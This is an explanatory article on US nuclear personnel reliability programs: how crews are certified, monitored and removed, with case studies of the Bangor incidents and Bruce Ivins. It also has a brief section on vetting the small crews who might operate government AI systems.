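# Nuclear personnel reliability programs and the vetting of small crews who operate critical systems

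## What personnel reliability programs are for

A government uses a personnel reliability program to select and continuously monitor the people who work with its nuclear weapons, so that it can take someone off the work when their health, conduct or judgment comes into doubt. The best documented programs are American. The US Defense Department runs the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) for people with nuclear weapons duties. The Energy Department, which builds the warheads, runs the Human Reliability Program (HRP) for people with access to nuclear materials, explosive devices and facilities. Russia, China and Pakistan have their own arrangements, but far less is public about them.

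Personnel reliability programs cover more people than those who could launch a nuclear weapon. In *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (1991), the Stanford physician Herbert Abrams cited Defense Department annual reports showing that the American program covered 119,625 people in 1975 and 66,510 in 1990. When he wrote, about 5,000 servicemen worked at the submarine base in Bangor, Washington. The program covered 1,024 of them, who looked after some 1,700 nuclear weapons.

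### What locks and rules leave over

Any nuclear force needs people who have access to the weapons, vaults and codes. A government could make its weapons very hard to fire by mistake if it were willing to take days to fire them, but governments that expect little warning of an attack want to be able to respond within minutes. Crews therefore keep some discretion, which states try to limit in several ways, including vetting.

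A security clearance is an official finding, after a background investigation, that a person may see information up to a given level of secrecy. The two-person rule (originally "two-man") means "no single individual allowed access to a weapon", in the wording of *Nuclear Weapon Safety* (1961), from Sandia Corporation, one of the laboratories that designed American warheads. A coded lock, which the American services call a permissive action link, keeps a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code.

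Vetting overlaps with all of these but doesn't replace any of them. Clearance investigations take place years apart, focus mostly on a person's past, and are meant to establish whether that person can keep secrets. Someone who can keep secrets may still be temporarily unfit to handle a warhead because of a new prescription or a death in the family. *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), the Department of Defense manual that governs the PRP, requires medical staff or others to report such changes to the commander, who decides whether the person stays on duty. Candidates need a clearance, but they must also meet many other requirements.

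Unlike vetting, the two-person rule requires no knowledge of either person and works as long as the two do not fail together. That assumption is weaker if nobody has checked either of them, so the Department of Defense lets someone whose background investigation is still open work on an interim certification, but does not let two such people form a team.

Coded locks come closest to making the custodian's character irrelevant, but they shift the need for trust from whoever holds the weapon to whoever holds the code, and during the Cold War some weapons had no such locks. Abrams (1986) pointed out in *Sources of Human Instability in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* that the US Navy had none on its submarine missiles, so a captain and several of his officers could decide to launch without permission from above. The navy claimed that at least 30 crew members would have to take part, though others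 thought the true number was lower. Land-based missiles were under tighter control. Four officers in two separate underground control centers had to act before a missile could launch, and any other center could send a command to stop it.

Abrams worried most about short-range battlefield weapons. He expected that in a crisis, commanders would hand out the codes early for fear of being too late. If he was right, the weapons would be unlocked just when the crews were most frightened and tired, and the quality of the crews would then matter more than in peacetime.

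### The failures that vetting is meant to prevent

The Defense Department's 1981 directive, which Abrams quotes, listed the harms to avoid: loss, theft, sabotage, unauthorized use, unauthorized destruction, accidental damage and jettison (a crew in trouble dropping its bomb). These are outcomes, but a commander who has to judge a person needs to know their causes, which are varied and call for quite different remedies.

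Impairment is the everyday risk. It can come from drink, drugs, illness, exhaustion or grief, and requires no bad intention. Abrams thought the lone serviceman "running amuck at the controls" mattered far less than the slow loss of alertness that comes with psychological trouble or regular drinking. He cites a soldier in Germany who was arrested for smoking hashish while guarding nuclear weapons. Another of his cases, unrelated to nuclear duty, shows that even an antihistamine can be dangerous. In May 1981 a Marine aircraft crashed on the deck of the carrier *Nimitz*, killing 14 people. Investigators found that the pilot had 6 to 11 times the normal blood level of the drug, which no military doctor had prescribed, and the navy blamed it together with other stress.

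There is no sharp line between impairment and negligence or plain error. Sandia Corporation's accident list for the 1950s includes a B-36 crew member who touched an exposed release cable in the bomb bay in 1957 and dropped a weapon, and a similar human error aboard a B-47 over South Carolina. The conventional explosive in the bomb went off both times, and in South Carolina it damaged civilian property. Global Security Review's *Meet the Human in Nuclear Deterrence* adds the dropped socket that led to the explosion of a Titan II missile at Damascus, Arkansas. Such errors are common wherever people run dangerous machines. IPPNW (2023), the international physicians' federation against nuclear war, cites a count by Congress's auditors in which human error contributed to 73% of the most serious US military aircraft accidents of 1994 and 1995. Vetting can help with a technician who repeatedly skips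 steps, but it can do very little to stop a careful one from dropping a tool. Preventing that kind of accident depends on better-designed tools and procedures.

Theft and sabotage require intent, and people who could misuse their authorized access to commit them are usually called "insiders". Guards and fences are of limited use against insiders, who are allowed to be there. John Walker, a navy petty officer and communications specialist on a Polaris missile submarine, was in the PRP. From 1968 he led a ring that sold classified documents, though no weapons, to the Soviet Union. In Abrams's view, the program failed both to predict his spying and to detect it.

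Unauthorized use is the failure people usually have in mind, and Sandia's engineers listed several ways it could happen. These included "psychotic action", enemy sabotage, the seizure of American weapons stationed with foreign forces, and a crew that fires on faulty local intelligence or misjudges a nuclear accident nearby. Such a crew might be sane, sober and loyal but believe that the war had started. A psychiatric interview would not flag its members, which is a good reason to keep the locks however well the screening goes.

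The engineers also saw that safety wires, seals on switches and strict handling rules, which stop people from causing an explosion unintentionally, are "not necessarily as effective" against a person or group that wants to cause one.

Coercion by outsiders is hard to guard against through screening at entry, because a person may be sound when interviewed and become vulnerable later. An outsider who cannot get in looks for someone inside who has debts, a secret or a vulnerable family. This is presumably part of why American officials may check the credit reports and police records of people already in the program, and why people in certain command-and-control posts face random counterintelligence polygraphs.

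### How the American program came about

Nuclear custody in the 1940s depended little on the stability of any one technician because of how the weapons were built and stored. Sandia Corporation's report explains how that changed. The first bombs were so complicated that trained crews needed many hours to prepare one, and in peacetime they kept the nuclear material physically apart from the rest of the weapon. In the early 1950s the material was still kept separate, but a mechanism could now insert it in flight.

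In the middle of the decade, designers began to seal the nuclear material inside the weapon to make warheads more efficient. Around the same time, the services asked for "wooden bombs", weapons that could sit on a shelf with little or no maintenance, because the growing stockpile was straining their logistics. As Soviet delivery systems improved and warning times shrank, commanders put a large part of the force on alert, ready within minutes. Together, these changes meant that an unstable man no longer needed a separate component and hours of work to have a working bomb.

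Officials soon began to worry about the men, and in 1957 and 1958 the Air Force put the problem to a committee of psychologists, psychiatrists and specialists in accident prevention. According to Abrams, the committee concluded that effective screening might make an unauthorized launch less likely, but that human fallibility made it impossible to safeguard every act involving nuclear weapons. Abrams's source is *Safing the Nukes*, a 1970 study by Larus for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. This is a modest claim for a screening program, and the later American record gives little reason to make a stronger one.

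In 1958, a sergeant who maintained nuclear weapons threatened to fire his pistol at a bomb in a suicide attempt. His supervisors talked him out of it, and the Pentagon kept the episode quiet. In June 1960, the Defense Department issued a safety directive that required positive measures against deliberate arming or launching without orders. In October 1961, Sandia's engineers called human behavior the least understood major factor in nuclear safety. They asked for coded locks on all alert weapons and said these locks might restore the intent of the two-man rule for weapons with a crew of one. Officials finally confirmed the 1958 episode in November 1962, when they announced strict screening in all the services for anyone who might control or handle nuclear weapons, according to *Defense Department Orders Precautions*, an unsigned retelling of that month's news.

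Since then the department has rewritten its rules about once a decade, and its concerns have changed. Drugs were hardly a concern before 1970, according to Larus, but by the 1980s they were the most common reason for removing people from the program. A revision in the late 1980s restricted the posts to US citizens and nationals. It also described the PRP as a peacetime program whose procedures might be impractical in war. Abrams noted that this left open the possibility that unscreened people would control the weapons in a crisis.

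The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (1993) gave the program's purpose as "the highest possible standards of individual reliability". The department's 2015 manual, last amended in 2022, keeps that aim and adds protecting the deterrent from "insider threats". The program's name may also be changing, since an April 2024 Air Force manual quoted by Inside Defense calls it the Personnel Reliability Assurance Program.

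### Who is covered

The Department of Defense sorts jobs by access to nuclear weapons and technical knowledge of them. Jobs that involve both are generally "critical", as are jobs on launch crews and jobs that involve handling certain codes. Jobs that involve access but not technical knowledge are "controlled". People with no access are outside the program, even if they serve in a nuclear unit. The examples below come from the department's manual.

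| Post | Class |
|---|---|
| Commander of a missile submarine or of a nuclear-armed air wing or squadron | Critical |
| Missile crew; pilot, navigator or bombardier of a delivery aircraft | Critical |
| Maintainer who could cause damage or an unauthorized launch | Critical |
| Custodian of the weapons | Critical |
| Person who sets or checks codes in the system for disabling weapons | Critical |
| Custodial agent | Controlled |
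| Convoy commander, armed escort or entry controller | Controlled |
| Crane operator or driver who moves the weapons | Controlled |
| Backup security force; crew of a transport aircraft without access | None |
| Clerk or cook in a nuclear unit | None |

Nuclear maintainers are held to a stricter class than armed guards because they have to know how the weapons work. Concern about such knowledge goes back at least to 1961, when Sandia Corporation's engineers complained that the manuals given to field crews were far too detailed and could help an unauthorized user set off a weapon.

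To keep the numbers down, the department also allows commanders to designate only as many posts as the mission needs, and requires the officers who certify people to review the list every year. NATO allies whose personnel have access to American nuclear weapons must run an equivalent program.

### Why the question now arises for AI

Abrams attributed the fall in the American headcount between 1975 and 1990 to fewer weapons, fewer storage sites, and automated security and surveillance systems that did the work of guards. The people who remained were still subject to the PRP.

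Governments may also come to rely on small crews for work that thousands of officials do now, if software takes over tax assessments, benefit decisions or police dispatching. A few operators would still have to be able to change, direct, deploy, monitor or shut down the system, and each would hold more power than any of the officials they replaced. An unlawful order in a large ministry has to pass through many people, some of whom may refuse, stall or talk to a newspaper. With a dozen operators there are far fewer chances of that, so it matters a great deal who they are and who picked them.

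The nuclear programs have decades of experience with picking such people, but they address two separate questions: whether a person is fit and dependable, and whether the person is loyal and to whom. The American criteria mostly concern fitness and dependability, including alertness, technical skill, emotional stability, and sound judgment. Only one item concerns loyalty, "Allegiance to the United States," and it means loyalty to a country. A ruler choosing the operators of a state's AI systems could make allegiance the top criterion and require that it be to himself.

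## How a person is certified for nuclear duty in the United States

In the Defense Department, one officer, the commander, decides whether each candidate is fit for nuclear duty. The department's manual calls the PRP "the commander's program" and makes the commander "exclusively accountable" for that judgment. The May 2022 version was still in force in July 2026, according to *DoW Manuals & Publications*, the official list from the department, which is now called the Department of War.

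The armed services add their own procedures. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024) reprints the manual and inserts Air Force rules between its paragraphs. It also defines "Personnel Reliability Assurance Program" as the Air Force's umbrella term for two programs, the PRP, which keeps its name, and Arming and Use of Force, a parallel program for Air Force security forces.

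### From assignment to signature

Any post on an Air Force missile crew is classed as critical, including a new lieutenant's. For most other posts, the class depends on access and technical knowledge, which the Department of Defense defines closely. "Access" means the opportunity to tamper with or modify a weapon, one of its critical components, or the codes and devices that control it. A visitor does not have access if certified people who could spot an unauthorized act are watching. "Technical knowledge" means knowing how to deliberately do something to a weapon that could arm, release, disable or detonate it and that normal monitoring could miss.

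Screening starts before a lieutenant leaves for training. For most serving personnel, a central office at the Air Force Personnel Center reviews their records and must decide within 60 days of the assignment notice. The office can turn down junior officers and most enlisted ranks without consulting the commander they would have worked for. For people who come straight from the Air Force Academy or officer training, their current commander does the screening instead, and the receiving base then reads their health and personnel records in full.

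A critical post requires eligibility for a Top Secret clearance. The Department of Defense requires an investigation completed with a favorable result within the past five years, and a new one after a break in service of more than two years. The Air Force now enrolls its people in continuous vetting, which monitors them between investigations, and has them fill in a new security questionnaire every five years. A controlled post needs only Secret eligibility and a less thorough investigation.

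Next, a "competent medical authority", who may be a doctor, a nurse practitioner or a physician assistant, reviews the lieutenant's medical, dental and mental health records for anything that could affect reliability. If the records are inadequate, the medical authority examines the candidate and adds a mental health consultation "when indicated". The manual doesn't require a psychological test or a psychiatric interview for everyone, so for a healthy 22-year-old with few medical records, the reviewer can find only problems that someone has already documented.

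The certifying official reads the personnel file and any other information the base has about the lieutenant's conduct, and must then interview the lieutenant in person. Under the manual, this interview may not be part of a routine briefing for newcomers. The official explains why the work matters, what the standards are, and that crew members must report problems in themselves and each other.

Two of the remaining requirements are looser than one might expect. The lieutenant has to show only "potential for technical proficiency" before certification. The Department of the Air Force allows the drug test to take place up to 30 duty days before or after the first certification, so a new crew member could in principle spend six working weeks on nuclear duty before taking it.

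Finally, the certifying official signs a form, and a clerk records the lieutenant as "certified critical" in the personnel system. The certification ends automatically when the lieutenant transfers out of PRP work, and lasts until then.

### Who decides what

The medical authority alone determines which medical facts are relevant to reliability, but it can only recommend an outcome. To protect privacy, Air Force medical staff may describe a condition in general terms, as long as the commander learns everything relevant to the decision. The commander can see only the parts of the health records that the medical authority has flagged, and only under its guidance.

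The certifying official decides whether to certify a person. This official normally also holds a PRP post of the highest class in the unit, and must have enough contact with subordinates to keep evaluating them. The reviewing official, one level up, screens and certifies the certifying official and manages the program. The Department of the Air Force does not let the same person fill both roles for one unit.

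A commander can certify someone without a second signature but needs the reviewing official's approval to decertify them. This protects people from a commander with a grudge. It does less to guard against a commander who is short of crew members and inclined to overlook a problem, since the officer who certifies the lieutenant also needs to fill the post.

### What the certifying official looks for

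The Department of Defense sets four qualifying criteria. A person with PRP duties must:

1. be dependable, mentally alert and technically proficient, to the degree that the job demands;
2. adapt to changes in the working environment, including emergencies;
3. show "allegiance to the United States", along with honesty, good judgment, a stable temperament and an ability to get on with other people;
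4. bring "a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty" to the job.

The manual doesn't define the fourth criterion. Presumably it is meant to exclude people who dislike the work enough to do it carelessly, or who might refuse to do it. A commander would have to judge it mostly from the interview.

The certifying official applies the criteria by working through nine suitability factors, each with lists of warning signs and things that can offset them. The table gives examples from the manual.

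| Factor | Counts against the candidate | Can count in mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Personal conduct | False statements; a secret that invites blackmail | Correcting the falsehood before being confronted; removing the grounds for blackmail |
| Mental health | A professional's opinion that a condition may impair judgment; refusing treatment | A recent professional opinion that the condition is under control; a temporary upset that has passed |
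| Money | Unpaid debts; unexplained wealth | Job loss, divorce or a medical emergency; honest efforts to repay |
| Crime | One serious crime or several lesser ones; credible allegations, even without a charge | Acquittal; pressure from others that has ended; clear rehabilitation |
| Drugs | Any misuse; failure to complete treatment | A single incident; use that was not recent; completed treatment |
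| Alcohol | Drunk driving; drinking on the job; binges | No pattern and no recent problem; a year's abstinence after treatment for a serious disorder |
| Sexual harassment and assault | Unwelcome advances; a hostile workplace; assault | Conduct long past, with nothing similar since |
| Security violations | Deliberate, repeated or negligent breaches | Inadvertent or rare breaches; poor training |
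| Misuse of computer systems | Unauthorized entry, changes or removal of equipment | An accident; a prompt attempt to put it right |

None of the nine deals with allegiance, although allegiance is one of the qualifying criteria. The manual seems to leave the assessment of allegiance largely to the clearance investigation.

Certification rests on what the manual calls "an overall common sense judgment" of the whole person, made case by case without scoring. A lieutenant who ran up debts during a parent's illness and is paying them off may therefore pass, while one with smaller debts who lied about them may not. Cannabis use before joining the military does not necessarily exclude anyone. Under the manual, commanders may not treat sexual orientation as a disqualifying factor.

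The weakness of such a standard is that two commanders can reach different conclusions from the same file. Rigid rules would be more consistent, but they would exclude people whose problems are over. They would also give everyone else a reason to hide their problems, which matters because the program relies on people to report their own.

Six conditions take the decision out of the commander's hands, at least on paper:

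- an alcohol use disorder, if the person then fails or skips the prescribed treatment;
- unauthorized dealing in, growing or making of controlled or illegal drugs, including cannabis products;
- having ever used a drug that could cause flashbacks;
- a diagnosis of severe substance use disorder;
- the certifying official's loss of confidence in the person's reliability;
- revocation of the person's security clearance.

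The fifth, loss of confidence, is more a commander's judgment than a rule. The same phrase appears among the warning signs under personal conduct, where the commander is only supposed to weigh it. In practice, the fifth lets a commander exclude someone without proving any of the other five.

The rules on alcohol and hallucinogens also differ. Someone removed from the program for an alcohol use disorder can apply to return after intensive treatment, a year of strict aftercare and a favorable psychological evaluation. In general, a person can requalify only if the original reason for disqualification no longer exists. Someone who took LSD once at 18 will always have taken it, so it is hard to see how that person could meet this condition.

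The Department of the Air Force adds a seventh disqualifier, a positive test for illegal drugs or for legal drugs taken without a prescription, once an investigation has confirmed it. This seems to conflict with the manual, which forbids the services to create additional PRP requirements. The Air Force also tells commanders not to use the PRP as a "quality control tool" or to reject people merely to avoid risk. It says a refusal is not a punishment and need not reflect badly on someone's fitness for other work.

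### Interim certification

Crews need people while investigations are under way, so the certifying official may grant the lieutenant an interim certification if only the Top Secret investigation is unfinished. For an interim certification, the Department of Defense requires an earlier investigation with a favorable result, either for Secret eligibility and closed within the past five years, or for Top Secret and closed within the past ten. The lieutenant must not have been out of government service for more than two years since that investigation.

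The Air Force has tightened this by cutting the ten years to five and requiring both the certifying official and the base's security office to read the candidate's new questionnaire and accept the risk. It has also abolished interim certification for controlled posts, leaving the exception only for critical posts, which are more dangerous. The difference is that an airman with interim certification for a critical post has already passed an investigation good enough for a controlled one, whereas an airman with interim certification for a controlled post might have no up-to-date investigation at all.

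Supervisors and the guards who control entry to the weapons area are told who has only interim certification, and the entry lists and badges also show it. The manual bans pairing two people with interim certification. It doesn't explain why, but the likely reason is that such a team might have no one whose background has been fully checked.

Invented numbers can illustrate how much this could matter. Suppose that one open investigation in 50 will turn up something serious, and that one finished investigation in 500 has missed something serious. If the two people's problems are unrelated, both members would be unsound in one of every 2,500 interim pairs, but in only one of every 25,000 pairs with one interim and one fully certified member. This advantage shrinks if the two are close friends or the same outsider has recruited both, and finishing the paperwork does not change that.

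### The Energy Department's program

The Energy Department's Human Reliability Program covers people who build, move and guard warheads and weapons material, most of whom work for contractors. Its rules, in Part 712 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, rely more on psychologists and divide each evaluation among more people.

A candidate at the Energy Department needs a Q clearance, the department's counterpart to Top Secret, and must then pass separate reviews by a supervisor, medical staff, management and the department's personnel security staff. All four reviews are repeated every year. The medical assessment includes a psychological evaluation for every candidate, whatever their health records show. A psychologist gives a standard test and conducts a semi-structured interview, in which some questions are fixed and others follow from the answers. The interview is repeated every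 year and the test every third year. Evaluating everyone may reveal problems that nobody has diagnosed, but it also creates more opportunities to flag a sound person by mistake.

The site's medical director sends a recommendation to a management official, who adds another, and a certifying official acting for the department decides. A contractor's managers can therefore argue for an employee they need, but they don't make the final decision. In a missile squadron, management and certification aren't separate, because the commander is the certifying official.

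The two departments also have different rules on hallucinogens. The Energy Department excludes anyone who has used them in the past five years or has had a flashback from earlier use. Someone who took LSD once at 18 could therefore work on a warhead at 30 as an Energy Department contractor, but could not maintain it for the Air Force.

### Britain and France

Abrams reported in 1991 that Britain had no special screening program for nuclear duty. Britain has Developed Vetting, its most thorough standard clearance, in which an investigator interviews the candidate at length about money, drink, health and private life. These questions overlap heavily with the PRP's suitability factors, but they are meant to determine whether someone can have access to highly sensitive information, and a central vetting service handles them rather than a submarine's commander. Britain has published nothing as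 detailed as the American manual, so outsiders can't easily tell how much its commanders add to this vetting.

Even less is public about how France screens its crews. Its military personnel need a secrecy clearance, which follows an official investigation. A special unit of gendarmes also helps the government keep control of the weapons, and it is separate from the air force and navy that would deliver them. These arrangements don't show what standard of health or temperament a French missile officer has to meet.

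## Continuous evaluation, suspension and removal

A certification reflects what officials knew about a person on the day they signed it. Over years of service, that person may divorce, fall into debt or start taking strong painkillers. The Department of Defense therefore requires certifying officials to observe everyone they have certified on a "frequent and consistent basis" and to combine what they see with reports from others. The Energy Department requires a full yearly review, but the PRP manual doesn't, so the PRP depends heavily on people passing on what they know.

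### Where the information comes from

A squadron commander can watch crews at work, in training and at briefings, but some certified people work where their certifying official rarely sees them. The Department of Defense requires a specific plan for each of these people that gives the official equal confidence by other means. These can include extra interviews and drug tests, calls to a reservist's civilian employer, and checks of medical, criminal and credit records. The department reviews these exceptions every year.

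The Department of the Air Force also limits how long someone can go unobserved. Reservists who go more than 75 days without nuclear duty or training come off the active list. So do people away on leave or deployment for more than 60 days if nobody can evaluate them there. Before these people return to duty, staff review their records for that period and the commander interviews them.

Commanders can't see most of what happens in a person's life, so people in the program have to report their own problems. In *AF improves its personnel reliability program* (Colón-Francia and Fortner, 2014), Air Force colonel Zannis Pappas says that an airman in an ordinary job might not need to tell the commander about a pending divorce, but one in the PRP must. Department of the Air Force rules also require people to tell clinic staff before any treatment that they are in the program, and to report treatment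 they get off base or by telehealth.

The same duty covers colleagues, and keeping quiet about another member's problem may lead the commander to doubt the silent person too.

Medical staff also warn the commander about treatment, medication or short-term stress that may impair someone's work. The Department of the Air Force requires them to notify the commander immediately about sedatives, narcotics and psychoactive drugs that could affect critical decisions. Some small munitions squadrons have no doctor, so a specially trained medical technician there may warn the commander first and then have a doctor review the case within one duty day.

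The Department of Defense lets victims of sexual assault report the assault confidentially. If they are temporarily unfit for duty, the medical authority can have them suspended without revealing why. With other kinds of trauma, such as a death in the family, the medical authority keeps the event private but has to disclose the diagnosis and treatment.

Drug tests don't depend on honest reporting. Everyone in uniform in the Air Force's program takes one each calendar year. Abrams gives some evidence that testing reduces drug use, although it covers the whole military, not just nuclear personnel. In a 1980 survey, 27% of respondents reported using drugs in the previous 30 days, and by 1985 the figure was about 14%. He thought that widespread urine tests and the "zero tolerance" policy of 1981 were almost certainly the cause. Some of the fall may reflect greater reluctance to admit drug use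 once the penalties had risen. Alcohol, which is legal and leaves the body within hours, proved much harder to control. Average drinking fell by about 35% between 1980 and 1988, but the rate of dependence hardly changed.

People in command-and-control posts are subject to random polygraphs. These are counterintelligence tests with questions about spying and sabotage, so someone who is depressed or drinking heavily could pass. The polygraph is the part of continuous evaluation that comes closest to a check on loyalty.

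### From reinvestigation to automated checks

The services once had different rules on how often to repeat the background investigation. The General Accounting Office's *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992) reported that the Army reinvestigated everyone in a critical post every five years, while the Air Force did so only for military personnel in such posts. The Navy had no reinvestigation requirement. The Department of Defense now requires a reinvestigation every five years for everyone in the program, including contractors.

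Problems can go unnoticed between checks made five years apart, so the government has been moving to automated checks that continuously search criminal, financial and other records and raise an alert when they find a possible problem. In the Department of the Air Force, the base security office passes relevant alerts to the program's administrators, who may have to notify the commander at once. People who don't complete the security questionnaire required every five years can lose their access and their place in the program.

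The department-wide manual still refers to five-year reinvestigations, but in practice the Air Force has replaced them with continuous checks and a periodic form. It also bars commanders from requesting a new investigation over information that continuous vetting has already reported and the central clearance office has ruled on. This avoids duplicate work, but a commander who thinks the clearance office was too lenient has to act on the existing evidence.

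Automated checks are good at finding problems that create a record, such as an arrest or an unpaid loan, but they are of little use for finding those that don't, such as a threat made to a roommate.

### Suspension and decertification

When a problem comes to light, the commander can suspend someone without starting to decertify them. The table gives the Department of Defense rules.

| Step | Who decides | Time limit |
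|---|---|---|
| Suspension | Certifying official | Three months, extendable in three-month steps to one year |
| Decision to decertify | Certifying official | Written reasons within 15 working days |
| Review of that decision | Reviewing official | Findings within 15 working days |
| Reinstatement | Head of the service or agency | None |

A commander can normally decide whether to suspend someone, but must suspend anyone suspected of suicidal behavior until a mental health assessment is complete. An alcohol-related incident or a diagnosis of alcohol use disorder also requires at least a suspension.

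If a problem still affects a suspended person's reliability, the Department of the Air Force requires the commander to finish decertifying them within a year of the suspension. Commanders who are suspended from nuclear duties may continue to perform the program's "administrative functions", but the Air Force does not define that phrase.

Before approving a decertification, the reviewing official can question the commander, the medical authority, personnel staff and the person concerned. An approved decertification goes on the person's permanent record. If the official rejects the decertification, the Air Force destroys the case file. This protects someone a commander has wrongly accused, but a later commander with similar suspicions may not learn about the first case.

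The Department of Defense lets each service decide how people can contest a decision. ClearanceJobs, a website for people with security clearances, compared the services' rules in 2025. The Army and the Navy let people submit a written rebuttal to the notice of decertification, and the Navy also lets its sailors and civilian employees appeal the reviewing official's decision. In the Air Force, people can only ask a higher authority to reconsider after the decision.

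Under Department of the Air Force rules, such a request goes up the chain of command to an office at Air Force headquarters. The certifying official and the reviewing official, who made the original decision, each add a recommendation. If the case concerns health, the office also receives a medical opinion.

Anyone whom the service reinstates has to go through the whole initial screening again.

### The cost of reporting a problem

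Removal from the program is officially not a punishment, but it may feel like one to a missile officer whose career depends on nuclear duty. This gives people a reason to hide the problems the program asks them to report.

Suppose a technician has started to drink too much and thinks that reporting it would carry a 1 in 3 risk of ending his nuclear career. If he hides it, he thinks he has a 1 in 10 chance of being caught. Being caught would be worse, say twice as bad as losing his career by reporting, because he would also have concealed the problem. His expected loss is then 2 × 1/10, or 1/5 of a career, if he hides the drinking and 1/3 if he reports it, so he will hide it if he cares only about his job.

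These numbers are invented, but the comparison suggests two ways to change his mind. The service can make discovery more likely through tests, record checks and reports from colleagues, or it can make reporting safer. The PRP does some of both. The Department of Defense counts successful treatment in a person's favor and refusal of treatment against them, and a temporary suspension lets someone recover without losing certification. But the program's lifetime ban for hallucinogens gives a person who tried LSD as a teenager a strong reason to hide it.

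Colleagues are in a similar position. If they report a friend, he may lose his job and everyone else may have to cover his shifts, while the danger of saying nothing can seem remote.

The reforms the Air Force announced in 2014 dealt mainly with paperwork. A review by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, and comments from airmen had both pointed to the administrative burden. According to Colón-Francia and Fortner, more than 12,000 Air Force personnel were in the program in 2012, and running it took nearly 38,000 hours of work at the bases. That is only about three hours per person per year, so the total was probably less of a problem than how people had to spend the time.

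The Air Force rewrote its manual to set one standard for every base and abolished the rules that lower headquarters had added. It also clarified the medical guidance, aiming to focus more on fitness for duty and less on bureaucracy, and stressed again that commanders were responsible for the program. Pappas summed up the approach to reporting as "when in doubt, report it".

There seems to be no published evidence on whether the reforms worked. The 2014 announcement set no target for hours saved or problems caught, and nothing in it made it less risky for an airman to admit to a problem. The 2024 Department of the Air Force manual keeps the ban on local additions, so that part of the reform has lasted. But the manual's stated purpose is again to "simplify and improve processes", which suggests that the earlier simplification did not go far enough.

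### Bangor, 1989 and 1990

In just over a year, four men with links to the submarine base at Bangor, Washington, killed themselves or other people. Abrams reports that all four had been certified under the PRP. None of the incidents involved tampering with a nuclear weapon.

On January 14, 1989, Patrick Jelly, an 18-year-old Marine, shot himself in the head with his rifle while on guard in a tower at the base's weapons facility. For several weeks he had talked about killing himself and claimed to be the reincarnation of a soldier who died in Vietnam. He had also punctured his arms with a needle and thread. Abrams thought Jelly would have lost his certification if anyone had reported this behavior.

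Six months later Tommy Metcalf, a member of the missile-firing team on the submarine *Alaska*, suffocated an elderly couple in their home after answering an advertisement they had placed. In August, police arrested Commander William Pawlyk for stabbing a man and a woman to death. Pawlyk had served on a missile submarine and held a command at Bangor, but by then he led a reserve unit in Portland, Oregon.

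The last case involved Shyam Drizpaul, 23, who did the same job as Metcalf on the submarine *Michigan*. On January 15, 1990, he shot and killed two crewmates in their living quarters. He then went to a pawn shop to get another pistol, killed the clerk, wounded her brother and later shot himself. Navy investigators found that people around him knew he drank heavily, carried an unregistered handgun and claimed to be a trained assassin, but nobody had told his superiors.

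GAO describes two cases from a Navy report of August 1991 without naming the men or the base, but the details match Jelly and Drizpaul. Servicemen who had heard the first man talk about suicide and reincarnation told investigators they hadn't reported it because he was always "joking around". The second man had also told people he would have no problem killing anyone. The Navy concluded that continuous evaluation had clearly failed in his case, and was seriously concerned about how reluctant servicemen were to inform on each other.

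This reluctance does not explain all four cases. Abrams mentions no warning signs that colleagues ignored in the cases of Metcalf or Pawlyk, and a Navy review reportedly found nothing wrong with Metcalf's screening. Even in the other two cases, a report might not have been enough. Suspension might well have saved Jelly's life by taking him off armed guard duty, but Drizpaul used his own pistol, and losing his nuclear certification would not have taken it away from him.

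The official in charge of nuclear matters at the Pentagon told GAO that peer reporting was "rarely a factor" in alerting supervisors to problems. The directive then in force didn't require it, but the Pentagon was already drafting a new one that did, with a warning that failing to report could cast doubt on a person's own reliability. The new rule made staying silent riskier, but it didn't change the fact that a serviceman who reported a friend could end the friend's career.

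### Bruce Ivins

The Army has a counterpart to the PRP for people who work with dangerous pathogens. Its hardest case is Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's biodefense laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. Much of the information about him was in medical records that officials never read, whereas at Bangor colleagues knew things that never reached the files.

In September and October 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax to journalists and members of Congress. The letters infected 22 people and killed five of them, according to Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Amerithrax Case*. The Justice Department concluded that Ivins had sent them. He killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors were preparing charges, so the case never went to trial.

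A federal judge later authorized a panel of psychiatric and forensic experts to study Ivins's records, including his sealed psychiatric files. In a report published in March 2011, they found that when he joined the laboratory in 1980, he already had a long history of mental illness that would have disqualified him from even a Secret clearance. CBS News reported that he had revealed a dangerous side to a psychiatrist about a year before the Army hired him. He gave her name on his disclosure forms, but background investigators never interviewed her or looked at her records.

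Ivins was not generally candid. The panel found that he had left his mental illness off medical forms and that officials had not followed up on his troubling behavior, according to The Washington Times (2011). The Arizona Daily Star quotes the panel's description of a decades-long pattern of "concealment and deceit". Relying on him to report his own problems would have revealed little, which makes it worse that investigators ignored the one name he gave them. Good Morning America's *2001 Anthrax Attacks Preventable* quotes the panel as saying that the disqualifying information was "readily available in the medical record".

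The panel also said that the attacks "could have been anticipated — and prevented", according to KUNC's *Army Could Have Prevented Anthrax Attacks* (2011). This claim is weaker than the finding about Ivins's clearance because it assumes that he was guilty. The Bend Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree* (2011) reported that the panel found the FBI's case persuasive. But a month earlier, a separate committee of scientists had concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not prove he did it, according to Physics Today's *Scientific evidence insufficient against Ivins in anthrax case, says independent review panel* (2011). The two groups weighed different evidence, since the scientists did not consider the FBI's psychological and behavioral work, as their National Academies report explains.

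Hindsight may also have influenced the panel, which read the files of a man investigators had already named as the attacker. Signs of danger are easier to pick out when the reader believes they led to murder. The panel's members didn't claim to have a general method for spotting such people. None of them believed that bioterrorists have a typical profile, according to Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012).

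Failing to check his records would have been a mistake even if someone else had mailed the letters. Lawfare quotes the panel's finding that only his involuntary commitment for psychiatric treatment had prevented a mass shooting, and a man in that condition should not have had access to anthrax.

Nuclear programs can miss records in the same way. The Department of Defense lets medical staff share service members' health information for the PRP without the members' consent, but civilians and contractors have to authorize it. The Department of the Air Force tells its clinics to give the central screening office all available health records, including those from before a person joined. Those records may not include a private psychiatrist's notes unless the candidate names the psychiatrist and someone requests the notes.

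## Error rates of screening, and what changes when few people are qualified

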